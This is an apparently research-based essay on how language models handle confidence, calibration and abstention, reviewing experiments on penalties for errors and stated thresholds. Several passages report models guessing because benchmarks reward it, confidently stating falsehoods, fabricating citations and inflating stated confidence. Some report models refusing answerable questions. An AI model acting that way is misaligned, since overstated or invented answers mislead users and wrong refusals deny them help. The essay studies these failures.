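Greedy decoding starts with "He", the most likely opening. After "He died in", 1915 has a probability of 0.25 / 0.45, or about 0.56, so the reply is "He died in 1915". A search for the most likely complete sentence would give the same reply, because its probability of 0.25 is higher than the 0.20 for "Hammershøi died in 1916". Yet 1916 is the more probable year overall. Both procedures would give 1916 if the probabilities of the years did not depend on the opening.

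In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measure confidence in a way that avoids the problem. They sample many replies at a temperature of 1, use another language model to reduce each one to a short answer, and count how often each answer occurs. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" count as the same answer. The model's semantic confidence is the share of replies that give the most common answer. In the table, that answer is 1916 and its share would be about 0.45. A system that gave users the most common answer would choose the favoured proposition more reliably than greedy decoding does, whereas a user who reads one sampled reply may see a different answer.

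### Reasoning before the answer

Many models now write out some reasoning before they answer, and the probabilities for the year then depend on that reasoning. Suppose the software samples the reasoning, which concludes in favour of 1916 in 45 runs out of a hundred and 1915 in 30. After a passage that concludes "so it must have been 1915", the model might give 1915 a probability of 0.98, and greedy decoding from that point would answer 1915. Because the random choice happens during the reasoning, a researcher who looked only at the last step would find near-certainty, although another run might have given 1916 an equally high probability.

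Reasoning can also make the right answer more likely, for instance by working out a date from other facts. But it makes confidence harder to measure. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a model's semantic confidence will be calibrated if the model can easily predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to end up with each answer. This prediction is harder when the answer depends on long reasoning the model has not yet written. In their experiments, models trained only to predict text were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not reliably when they reasoned first.

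*Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) finds that calibration also varies across stages of reasoning, depending on the training method. A model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, was poorly calibrated before it began to reason. With another method, wrong lines of reasoning could receive higher confidence than right ones, so discarding the least confident answers made the results worse.

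Reasoning also seems to make models more likely to commit to an answer. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with and without reasoning on 15,000 questions. Half of the questions lacked necessary information or rested on a false premise, so the correct response was to refuse. With reasoning at its highest setting, GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 61 to 77 per cent, but its rate of correct refusals on the others fell from 79 to 63 per cent. Accuracy rose and correct refusals fell for all four models.

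### What training rewards

Decoding can only use the probabilities that training has produced. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the network learns to predict text. Let pᵢ be how often answer i follows a certain kind of question in the text, and let qᵢ be the probability that the model gives it. The average penalty is

−(p₁ log q₁ + p₂ log q₂ + …),

which is lowest when every qᵢ equals pᵢ. So the network does best by reproducing the distribution. Nakkiran and colleagues explain in similar terms why calibration tends to follow. If a model is 70 per cent confident on a set of questions but right on only 60 per cent of them, it could reduce its penalty by lowering those probabilities, and pretraining should find such an easy improvement.

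Rewarding whole answers has a different effect. Suppose a developer trains a model on many questions like the one about Hammershøi, with a reward of R for a right answer, −W for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know". If answer i is right with probability pᵢ and the model gives it with probability qᵢ, the average reward is the sum, over all the years, of

qᵢ × (pᵢR − (1 − pᵢ)W).

Expected reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on the single best reply. If R and W are both 1, answering 1916 has an expected reward of 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.10, so the best reply is "I don't know". If W is 0, answering 1916 has an expected reward of 0.45R, and the best policy is to give that answer every time. Real training usually stops well short of these extremes, but it pushes the model toward them. A model trained this way can come to favour one answer even when the software samples its words.

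The formula does not include a separate risk function. Reinforcement learning normally maximises average reward, which makes it risk-neutral, so any caution about errors has to come from the size of W.

### Grading without a penalty for errors

In many tests of language models, W is 0. A typical test awards a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this scoring helps explain why models still hallucinate, meaning that they confidently state plausible falsehoods. Of the ten popular evaluations they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

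When W is 0, the threshold W / (R + W) in the commitment rule is also 0. Since ρ(p) is above 0 whenever p is, guessing is better than abstaining at any probability above 0, and equally good at 0. This holds for every risk function, because a wrong guess scores the same as an abstention.

The published version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), proves the same result for a test-taker with any beliefs about which answer the grader will accept. If the list of possible answers is finite and at least one is right, some answer has a probability above 0 of earning the point. That answer has a higher expected score than abstaining.

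Kalai and colleagues give an example of how such scoring favours guessers. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which abstained more and made far fewer errors. Developers use scores like these to choose between models, training data and methods, so the tests can favour guessing even if nobody trains a model on them directly. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary for general readers, says that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations but set the wrong incentives. Kalai and colleagues propose stating in each question the penalty for a wrong answer.

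The proof is about whether to guess, and it doesn't show how confident the guess should sound. A grader that looks only for the right year might give "probably 1916" the same point as "1916". Kalai and colleagues say these tests give no credit for answers that express uncertainty. That would explain why hedges disappear, but whether it's true depends on how each grader treats a hedged guess. Examples of confident replies in the training data could also make hedges disappear.

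### Replies to the grading argument

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the idea that models guess because of incentives. It argues that the word "guess" implies that the model could have withheld an answer, whereas a language model can only generate text, so incentives change only the style of what it writes. But "I don't know" is also text, and training can make a model more likely to write it, as GPT-5-mini's abstentions on SimpleQA show. The objection would succeed if the network had no information about which of its answers were likely to be wrong, but evidence that base models are often calibrated suggests that it has some.

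*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) takes a more moderate view, that incentives amplify errors that have other causes, such as gaps and mistakes in the training data. Kalai and colleagues would largely agree. They argue that pretraining produces errors even when the training text contains none, because a network cannot infer an arbitrary fact such as a birthday from a general pattern. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the text appear only once, they expect a model fresh from pretraining to get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. They use grading to explain why later training does not remove more of these errors. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* also notes that a language model used as a grader may mark a fluent falsehood as correct. Guessing then has an even higher expected score than the commitment rule implies, because a wrong answer can also get the point.

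It is harder to show how much of the problem comes from incentives. A model might invent a reference because it has learned that abstaining scores no points, or because it cannot tell that the reference is false. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both causes but do not separate them by experiment. It proposes comparing questions about obscure works that exist with questions that have no answer. The model can retrieve the facts almost equally well in both cases, but the honest reply is different. Without such evidence, the argument shows what a model would do if it maximised its test score, but not that existing models guess for this reason.

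### Calibration after post-training

Post-training often makes a model's probabilities less reliable as measures of confidence. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and much less so afterwards, according to OpenAI charts that Kalai and colleagues reproduce. Nakkiran and colleagues found a similar pattern in open-ended answers. They tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, and only those without post-training were reliably calibrated.

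*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) measures how often one model, Tülu 3 8B, made confident errors at successive stages of its training. These errors made up 0.28 per cent of answers after pretraining and 1.16 per cent after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example replies. They made up 3.83 per cent after two further stages, preference optimisation, which makes preferred replies more likely than rejected ones, and reinforcement learning with automatic checks. Answers were about three tokens long at every stage, so a change in length cannot explain the rise.

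A model can make more confident errors without getting worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, compared stages of training in four families of open models. Between supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation, the gap between average confidence and accuracy on multiple-choice questions grew by 0.093, while accuracy hardly changed. AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, also stayed nearly the same after Moon corrected for the overall increase in confidence. These results are consistent with sharpening, in which training makes high probabilities higher and low ones lower.

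If post-training sharpens the Hammershøi distribution as much as halving the temperature would, the probability of 1916 rises from 0.45 to about 0.62. Greedy decoding still gives the same answer, and sampling gives it more often. The sharpening adds no information about when Hammershøi died, so if 0.45 was calibrated, 0.62 is overconfident.

Some kinds of post-training can improve calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compares three ways of training a small Qwen3 model on the same data. After supervised fine-tuning, the model's average gap between confidence and accuracy was only 0.034 and its AUROC was 0.879. Reinforcement learning improved accuracy but gave a lower AUROC of 0.809. This seems to conflict with the results for Tülu 3, where supervised fine-tuning quadrupled the rate of confident errors. The difference may lie in the data, because Qwen3 was trained on the same seven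 tasks used in the tests, while Tülu 3 was trained on a general mixture. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to match its training data, so it should help calibration most on similar questions.

Asking the model to check its answer does not avoid the problem either. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models trained to follow instructions are overconfident specifically when they assess their own answers.

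### Committing under a range of probabilities

A single distribution can hide how firmly the model favours its top answer. In *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) replace it with a credal set, a set of distributions all compatible with the evidence, which is an idea Levi also helped to develop. To build the set, they add several small trainable components, called adapters, to one fixed network. Each adapter is trained on the same data with different settings and gives its own probabilities.

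An answer's lower probability is the lowest probability that any adapter gives it, and its upper probability is the highest. The system discards an answer if its upper probability is below another answer's lower probability. If only one answer is left, the system commits to it. Otherwise, it presents all the remaining answers.

Suppose three adapters give the following probabilities.

| Adapter | 1916 | 1915 | 1918 | Other years |
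|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

The lower probability of 1916 is 0.35, which eliminates 1918 and the other years. But the upper probability of 1915 is 0.40, so the system presents both 1916 and 1915. If all three adapters had given the same probabilities as B, the average would be the same, but the system would commit to 1916.

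Under risk weighting, a thinker commits to an answer if her single credence in it is high enough, given the values of R and W. The credal rule has no R, W or risk function, and it yields a single answer only if that answer stays ahead across the whole range of distributions. Either rule can yield a single answer when the other does not. When the adapters agree on 0.45, the credal rule yields 1916, but a thinker with R = W abstains if she is risk-neutral or risk-averse. When the adapters disagree as in the table, the credal rule yields two years even on a quiz with no penalty for errors, where a thinker using risk weighting would guess. The paper covers penalties for errors separately in an appendix.

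Manchingal and colleagues tested the method on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, the models committed to an answer 73 to 91 per cent of the time, and 89 to 98 per cent of those answers were correct. When the researchers corrupted the text the questions relied on, the commitment rate fell from 87–92 per cent to 65–71 per cent. For open-ended questions, the method adds up the probabilities of sentences with the same meaning, so an answer can still be chosen when its probability is split across several wordings.

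The authors stress that their rule needs no threshold, but the number of adapters still affects how cautious the system is. Adding adapters can only widen the ranges, so a system with ten may not commit where one with five would. The adapters also share the same network and training data, so they can all make the same mistake. If the data gave the wrong year for Hammershøi's death, the range could be very narrow and the system would commit to that year.

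## Whether models commit less when errors cost more

If a language model's answers are risk-weighted choices, the model should abstain more often as the penalty for errors, W, increases. Raising W raises the threshold W / (R + W) in the commitment rule but does not change ρ(p). So if a chatbot says "I don't know" when asked what year Hammershøi died, it should not answer "1916" under a higher penalty. Experimenters can test this by asking the same questions under different penalties, without measuring credences.

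### Penalties stated in the prompt

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, ran this check with a test called RiskEval. The prompt offers one point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining and a loss of λ points for a wrong answer, with λ as high as 100. A risk-neutral model with confidence c should answer when

c ≥ λ / (1 + λ),

which is the commitment rule with R = 1 and W = λ. The threshold is 0.5 when λ is 1, about 0.91 when λ is 10 and about 0.99 when λ is 100. The questions came from GSM8K (school arithmetic problems), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many fields).

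The models almost never abstained, even at the highest penalties. Their stated confidence also stayed flat, which is appropriate because a penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right. But if confidence stays flat while the threshold for answering rises, the models should abstain more often.

Wang and colleagues measure the damage as regret, the expected points a model gives up by its own lights. If the model makes the choice that its stated confidence recommends, its regret is 0. Otherwise it is

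(1 + λ) × |c − λ / (1 + λ)|.

For example, a model that answers with a confidence of 0.8 when λ is 10 has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2. Abstaining would have scored 0, so the model's regret is 1.2. Large penalties inflate this number, so the researchers also divide it by 1 + λ, which leaves the distance between the confidence and the threshold. Even after this correction, average regret on the two harder sets of questions rose almost steadily with the penalty.

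On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini stated an average confidence of 0.67, and its decisions agreed with the rule only 26 per cent of the time. The best of the ten models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 62 per cent. But a model can do well on this measure by overstating its confidence, because the rule then favours answering, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's stated confidence was extremely inflated on these questions. Telling the models to use their confidence in deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

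The risk-weighted account can accommodate a model that never abstains, but only by giving it an attitude to risk that nobody would defend. A model with a credence of 0.67 that answers when λ is 100 must have ρ(0.67) above 0.99. If ρ(p) = p^k, then k must be below about 0.025. A 1 per cent chance of being right would then get a decision weight of about 0.89, so the model would accept nearly any gamble.

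The stated confidence may also differ from the credence behind the decision, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. The models might be nearly certain of their answers but report only modest confidence when asked. They would then be consistent but very overconfident, since most of their answers on Humanity's Last Exam were wrong. Many of the ten models were the smaller or cheaper ones in their families, so the result may not hold for the strongest models.

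### A threshold of the model's own

Another experiment seems to show the opposite. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options. They first made each model choose an option and recorded the probability it gave to its choice, rescaled to match how often the model was right on other questions. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain, and told the model to choose it if no answer was clearly correct.

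A model's confidence in the first round predicted which questions it would decline in the second. For GPT-4o, confidence was a far better predictor than question difficulty, subject matter or the availability of relevant text on Wikipedia. From these decisions the researchers inferred each model's implicit threshold, the confidence at which it is equally likely to answer or abstain. This was about 77 per cent for GPT-4o and 38.6 per cent for Google's Gemma 3 27B. A risk-neutral chooser with GPT-4o's threshold would treat an error as more than three times as bad as a right answer is good, and one with Gemma's would treat it as about 0.63 times as bad. The shift from abstaining to answering is gradual, though. Gemma still abstained about a quarter of the time when its confidence was 18 percentage points above its threshold.

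A third factor could produce this correlation by both lowering confidence and causing abstention. To test for a causal link, Kumaran and colleagues altered Gemma's activations. They averaged its activations on questions where it strongly favoured an answer over abstaining, subtracted the average for questions where it did so only weakly, and added or removed the difference while Gemma processed 500 new questions. Pushing Gemma towards low confidence raised the abstention rate to 66.5 per cent, and pushing it towards high confidence lowered the rate to 7 per cent. About two thirds of the effect came from moving probability between the abstention option and the real answers, and about a quarter from a change in how likely Gemma was to abstain at a given confidence.

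The researchers chose the two groups of questions partly by how much probability Gemma assigned to abstaining, so the difference between the groups may reflect a tendency to abstain as well as a level of confidence. This is a weakness in the method, but the experiment still shows that the internal state associated with high or low confidence affects whether the model commits, as a credence should.

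These findings are compatible with RiskEval because a commitment rule has two inputs, a credence and a threshold. Kumaran and colleagues studied the effect of confidence under fixed instructions, while Wang and colleagues kept the questions fixed and varied the penalty for errors, which should determine the threshold. A chatbot that answered whenever its credence was above 0.4, whatever the prompt said about penalties, would decline a question at 0.3 and answer one at 0.45. Lowering its credences would make it abstain more, but it would abstain just as often at a penalty of 1 as at a penalty of 100. If most of its credences were above 0.4, it would hardly ever abstain.

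In a final round, Kumaran and colleagues tried to replace the models' own thresholds with stated ones. The prompt told the model to rate its confidence silently and to answer only if this was above a stated threshold, which ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. Models abstained more often as the threshold rose. The table shows how closely three models followed the instruction. The weight is the number of points the stated threshold must rise to offset a one-point rise in confidence, so a model that followed the instruction exactly would have a weight of 1. With a confidence of 80 per cent, it would also answer and abstain equally often at a stated threshold of 80.

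| Model | Abstention without a stated threshold | Implicit threshold | Weight on own confidence | Stated threshold at which 80% confidence gives an even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57% | 77% | 1.80 | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27% | 38.6% | 0.66 | 54% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 82% | 74% | 1.05 | 76% |

DeepSeek came close to following the prompt's rule. GPT-4o was much too cautious, and Gemma gave its own confidence too little weight. GPT-4o's figure would fit a risk function with ρ(0.8) at about 0.46, which is more risk-averse than ρ(p) = p². But the prompt stated a rule and offered no points, so the same figure could also come from a failure to follow the rule, or from a mismatch between the researchers' rescaled confidence and whatever the model relied on.

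This prompt also made the task easier than RiskEval does, because it stated the required confidence instead of leaving the model to work it out from a penalty. With the original wording, Gemma still abstained on fewer than 5 per cent of questions until the stated level reached 80 per cent. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases and used the one under which Gemma always abstained at a level of 100 per cent. Gemma's weight of 0.66 therefore describes its behaviour under a prompt selected for making it abstain. None of the models wrote out reasoning before responding, and GPT-4o and Gemma 3 are now old.

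### Reversals that no attitude to risk explains

Moon tested whether models follow the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed. The prompt states a threshold t. A right answer scores 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention t. Compared with abstaining, a right answer gains 1 − t and a wrong answer loses t, so W / (R + W) is t. Twelve models answered short factual questions. They were checkpoints (saved versions) from three stages of post-training in the study's four families of open models, which have 3 to 8 billion parameters.

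The abstention rate depended heavily on how the prompt offered abstention. At a threshold of 0.75, the checkpoints abstained on an average of 20 per cent of questions. When Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'", the rate rose to 91 per cent. The same line raised it from 4 to 54 per cent when the prompt contained no scoring rule. But raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it.

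On some questions, a checkpoint declined to answer at a low threshold but answered at a higher one. Without the extra line, Moon found such reversals across five thresholds on 13.5 per cent of items on average, and on up to 40 per cent for one checkpoint.

Such reversals are worse for the risk-weighted account than a flat rate of abstention. Under this scoring rule, answering is worth ρ(p) and abstaining is worth t, so a thinker should answer when ρ(p) > t. A thinker with a credence of 0.85 who is risk-neutral answers at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.75 and abstains at 0.9. If instead ρ(p) = p², answering is worth 0.72 to her, so she answers only at 0.5. If ρ(p) = √p, it is worth 0.92, so she answers at all three. Her attitude to risk determines where she stops answering, but in each case, once she stops, she does not start again at a higher threshold.

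She would abstain at 0.5 and answer at 0.9 only if ρ(p) were both at most 0.5 and at least 0.9. This is impossible, so no increasing risk function, however cautious or reckless, can produce the pattern. A special dislike of errors can't explain it either, because as long as she prefers more points to fewer, a higher t makes abstaining more attractive without changing the value of answering.

Moon points out that two explanations remain open. The number in the prompt might change the model's credence in its answer, in which case there is no single p for the argument to apply to. Or the decisions might be somewhat noisy, so that a model close to indifferent flips when one number in the prompt changes. Noise could explain many of the individual reversals. It does not explain the average fall of 5.5 points well, because random slips by a model that otherwise followed the rule would not make it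 answer more often as the threshold rose.

The flat 91 per cent could be reasonable, because a model that gave nearly all its answers a credence below 0.5 would be right to abstain at every threshold. With the extra line, one checkpoint declined 483 of 500 questions at a threshold of 0.5, and it got only 32 per cent right when forced to answer the same questions. Its caution therefore had some basis, but it failed to pick out the questions it could answer. When Moon recalibrated the checkpoints' P(True) scores, the models' assessments of whether their own answers were true, an average of 46 per cent of answers had a probability above 0.5, and 71 per cent of these were right.

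Lacking a usable credence doesn't seem to fully explain why models fail to apply a threshold, because they mostly failed even when Moon supplied one. The prompt showed a checkpoint its own answer, stated the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. The average score was 0.037, on a scale where 1 means following the threshold perfectly and 0 means ignoring it. Two of the four families seem to have relied partly on their own estimate instead of the supplied probability, so the test doesn't completely isolate how models apply the threshold. But the family that relied most heavily on the supplied probability also failed to apply the threshold consistently.

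Eight other open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, did little better. With the extra line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed their abstention rates by −0.6 to +4.8 percentage points. Two of them applied a supplied probability fairly well, but their decisions about their own answers barely changed.

### Evidence from larger models

Moon reports that four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose in a case study by Kalai and colleagues, which used the same rule. The study tested the models on 4,326 SimpleQA questions, according to *Reproducing the experiments*, the guide to its code. The finished versions of Moon's four small models, tested on questions from a corrected edition of SimpleQA, showed no detectable increase in abstention between thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9. Scale may therefore affect whether a model responds to a stated penalty for errors at all.

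However, the frontier models did not respond enough. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored less than they would have by abstaining on every question. Since an abstention scores t, answering a set of questions raises the score only if more than a fraction t of the answers are right. At a threshold of 0.75, then, each model was right on less than three quarters of the questions it answered. A model would get this result if it applied the rule correctly to inflated credences, or if its credences were sound but it raised its threshold too little, and we can't tell from the scores which happened.

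*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) shows more clearly where the reasoning fails, though its models date from 2024. It tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on four-option GPQA questions under six combinations of reward and penalty. Overall, refusals increased only slightly with the penalty. When a right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost eight, the most responsive model refused 22 per cent of the questions and the other two refused 5 or 6 per cent.

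One of the combinations provides a test that doesn't depend on the risk function. If a right answer earns nothing and a wrong one loses a point, answering is worth −1 + ρ(p), which is below 0 unless the model is certain, so a model should refuse every question it has any doubt about. The three models refused between 6 and 42 per cent of questions. They also made the opposite mistake, occasionally refusing when wrong answers lost no points.

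In principle the models could do the necessary arithmetic. In a version of the task without knowledge questions, they had to decide whether to open one of four boxes, exactly one of which held a prize. They refused at least 93 per cent of the time when opening a box had a negative expected score, and never refused when errors carried no penalty. The researchers read 100 of the models' written explanations in each task. The models calculated an expected value in 95 of the explanations for the box game but in only 4 of those for the science questions, where they otherwise relied on impressions of how risky the situation seemed.

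One of these explanations gives a confidence of 0.95, a reward of 1 and a penalty of 8, and concludes that the possible loss outweighs the possible gain. But the expected score of answering is 0.95 − 0.05 × 8 = 0.55. Risk aversion would justify refusing only if it were stronger than ρ(p) = p². A thinker with that function would still answer, because 0.95² is about 0.90 and the threshold is about 0.89. The exponent would have to be about 2.3 or more. It seems more likely that the model reacted to the size of the penalty without combining it with the 0.95 confidence.

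If models have difficulty combining the steps, separating them should help. The researchers split the task into answering the question, estimating the probability of being right, and choosing by expected value. They report that this improved the models' scores, especially when penalties were high. Moon found part of the same pattern in small models, which followed the threshold somewhat better in an abstract version of the test without the question and answer.

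Newer models appear in UtilityBench, the test by Lei and colleagues, which gives each question its own error cost. A wrong dose of medicine costs more than a slip in algebra. Language models set these costs by repeatedly picking the questions with the most and least serious consequences from groups of four, and the researchers compared a selection with human judgements. Refusing an answerable question also has a cost, normally 2, because the user must then look for help elsewhere. If L is the cost of an error and C the cost of refusing, a model should answer when

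p ≥ (L − C) / (1 + L).

This is the commitment rule for a risk-neutral thinker who scores −C instead of 0 for abstaining. With an error penalty of 8, the threshold is about 0.67, compared with 0.89 if abstaining had no penalty. If the error penalty is 2 or less, the model should always answer.

Among 20 models, the more capable ones were not always better at judging when to answer. GPT-5.6 Sol got 75 per cent of the answerable questions right, compared with 61 per cent for GPT-5. But it also declined fewer of the questions that have no proper answer, and its overall utility score was slightly lower, at 0.730 against 0.735 for GPT-5. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the highest score, 0.823, and answered 43 per cent of all the questions, while GPT-5.6 Sol answered 67 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol did better in low-stakes subjects but lost more in high-stakes ones.

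UtilityBench shows which models' caution suits the stakes, but not whether the stakes cause the caution. Its high-stakes questions are about different subjects from its low-stakes ones, so a model might refuse medical questions because it has learned to be careful about medicine. To show that the stakes themselves matter, an experiment has to ask the same question with different stakes, as the other experiments do.

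### Applying the threshold outside the model

If a model gives usable confidences but doesn't adjust for the penalty, ordinary software can decide when to show its answer. The software shows the answer if the confidence score is above W / (R + W), and "I don't know" otherwise. Wang and colleagues did this with stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, it raised the average score of all ten models. GPT-5-nano's rose from −0.69 to −0.004 and Gemini 3 Flash's from −0.52 to −0.17, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. All ten averages were still below 0, the score for never answering, because the stated confidences were inflated and the software let through too many wrong answers.

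Moon used P(True), after first recalibrating it on questions with known answers. The system answered 46 per cent of questions at a threshold of 0.5, 17 per cent at 0.75 and 4 per cent at 0.9. Reversals are impossible in such a system because it compares the same score with every threshold. The system clearly outscored the "I abstain" prompt at 0.5, but not at 0.75, and at 0.9 neither scored much differently from abstaining every time. Recalibration also depends on having similar questions to learn from. When Moon recalibrated the system on one set of trivia questions and used it on another set about more obscure subjects, it scored worse at 0.75 than if it had never answered.

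A system of this kind satisfies the commitment rule by design, and its operator could add a risk function by comparing ρ(p) with the threshold. But the software around the network applies the rule. The network supplies a candidate and a number, which would be the same if the penalty were ten times as high. Whether this counts as a believer that weighs its risks depends on whether we mean the network or the whole product, and a user who sees only the final reply cannot tell the two apart.

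### Training models to abstain

Training could instead build the threshold into the network. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B, one of the open models, to answer or abstain correctly at stated thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, then tested it at other thresholds. It answered 31 per cent of questions at 0.5 but only 17 per cent at 0.3, where it should have answered more. A version trained on four thresholds did better, answering 64 per cent at 0.3, 27 per cent at 0.5 and 5 per cent at 0.75, with almost no reversals. But when Moon put the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question, this version answered 93 per cent of questions at 0.75. Its abstentions without that sentence are therefore weak evidence that it has learned to weigh the penalty for errors.

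*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of training using Qwen3-14B. The first used reinforcement learning with a stated threshold τ. The model received 1 − τ for a right answer and −τ for a wrong one, so answering had a positive expected reward when the probability p of being right was above τ. The second left the answering model unchanged and trained a separate selector, a second version of the network that takes a question and a proposed answer and estimates the probability that the answer is right. Software then showed only the answers whose estimate was above τ.

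The reinforcement learning brought no consistent gains. The selector did better than thresholding the original model's recalibrated P(True). On trivia questions, at two thresholds, it raised the share of questions answered from 20.2 to 30.9 per cent and cut the share of wrong answers from 23.0 to 14.5 per cent. But Terven and colleagues had trained it on questions from the same collection. On a different collection, it again did better than thresholding P(True) but scored lower than a system that always abstained.

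Training may work better when the penalty never changes. Moon cites experiments by Mohamadi and colleagues in which a model given the penalty in its prompt responded to it only weakly. Separate models, each trained with a single penalty, did better, and at high penalties they beat a threshold applied from outside. Each of these models in effect has a fixed W, set by its developer. It can be suitably cautious for the job it was trained for, but a user should not expect it to become more careful when told that a mistake about Hammershøi would be unusually serious.

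## Stated confidence and readiness to stand by an answer

A language model's stated confidence might reflect how willing it is to stand by an answer rather than how likely the answer is to be right. Most people would read "90% confident" as a probability of being right, and software that shows only high-confidence answers works best if the number measures that. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested whether stated confidence better predicts that an answer is right or that the model will later agree to give it to a user.

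### Rating an answer and deciding whether to give it

A model first answers a question. In a separate conversation, it receives the question and its answer and rates how likely the answer is to be correct, using either one of ten labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain" or a number from 0 to 100. The rating prompt does not mention a later decision. In another conversation, the model receives the question and answer again, without the rating, and either passes the answer to a user or abstains, in which case the user gets "I don't know". The standard prompt for this decision includes a warning that some questions have no correct option and that it is better to be safe than sorry.

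Kumaran also recorded the model's token-probability confidence when it answered, and rescaled it using other questions. For each kind of confidence, the study then calculates

gap = AUROC for abstention − AUROC for correctness.

The AUROC for correctness is the chance that a right answer has a higher confidence than a wrong one. The AUROC for abstention is the chance that an answer the model gives has a higher confidence than one it withholds. If the abstention AUROC minus the correctness AUROC is positive, confidence is a better predictor of the model's decision to give or withhold an answer than of whether the answer is correct.

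Four models answered without writing out any reasoning. Kumaran tested each on multiple-choice versions of SimpleQA and MMLU-Pro, a harder test of science and technical subjects. Across the eight pairs of model and test, the median gap was +0.13 for the labels, +0.20 for the numbers and only +0.018 for token-probability confidence. The median for the numbers leaves out Gemma 4 on MMLU-Pro, because that model rated more than 98 per cent of its answers at 100. The table shows the AUROCs on SimpleQA for the labels and token-probability confidence.

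| Model | Labels: right or wrong | Labels: pass on or withhold | Token probability: right or wrong | Token probability: pass on or withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.67 |

Gemma 4's confidence labels predicted its decisions well but were hardly better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The contrast between the two kinds of confidence is weaker for Gemma 3 and GPT-4o, whose token probabilities also predicted decisions better than they predicted correctness on this test. When Kumaran removed the warning from the prompt, GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA fell from 72 to 35 per cent, but the median gaps across the eight pairs changed little.

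Kumaran then tested four models that reason before answering, including Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2, on four sets of questions. The gap for the labels was positive in 15 of the 16 pairs of model and question set, with a median of +0.16. Token probabilities were available for only seven pairs, and their gap was close to 0. They also predicted correctness less well than before, since the labels separated right answers from wrong ones better in four of the seven pairs. This may be because a model that has finished reasoning often gives one option nearly all the probability. So for reasoning models, stated confidence may be the best available measure of correctness, even though it predicts the model's decisions better than it predicts correctness.

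### Stated confidence passed through a threshold

Stated confidence can produce a positive gap even if it measures only the chance of being right. Suppose a thinker's credence is 0.8 for half of her answers and 0.4 for the other half, she is perfectly calibrated, and she commits to an answer whenever her credence in it is above 0.6. Her credence predicts her decisions perfectly, so its AUROC for abstention is 1. But some of her likelier answers are wrong and some of her less likely ones are right, so its AUROC for correctness is only about 0.71. Following the commitment rule is therefore enough to produce a gap of 0.29, which is larger than any in the table.

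Kumaran recognises this deflationary reading, on which stated confidence is a noisy estimate of correctness and the model abstains when the estimate is too low. Kumaran tests this by fitting a straight line that predicts stated confidence from token-probability confidence, and keeping the remainder. For instance, if answers with a token probability of 0.7 typically get a stated confidence of 0.8, one that gets 0.95 has a remainder of 0.15. Kumaran argues that on the deflationary reading the remainder is just noise and should predict nothing. If stated confidence also contains a separate readiness to commit, the remainder should predict the model's decisions but not whether its answers are right.

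When Kumaran removed from the labels whatever token probability could predict, the remainder had a median AUROC of 0.64 for abstention and 0.49 for correctness across the eight pairs without reasoning. When he instead removed from token probability whatever the labels could predict, the remainder still had a median AUROC of 0.69 for correctness.

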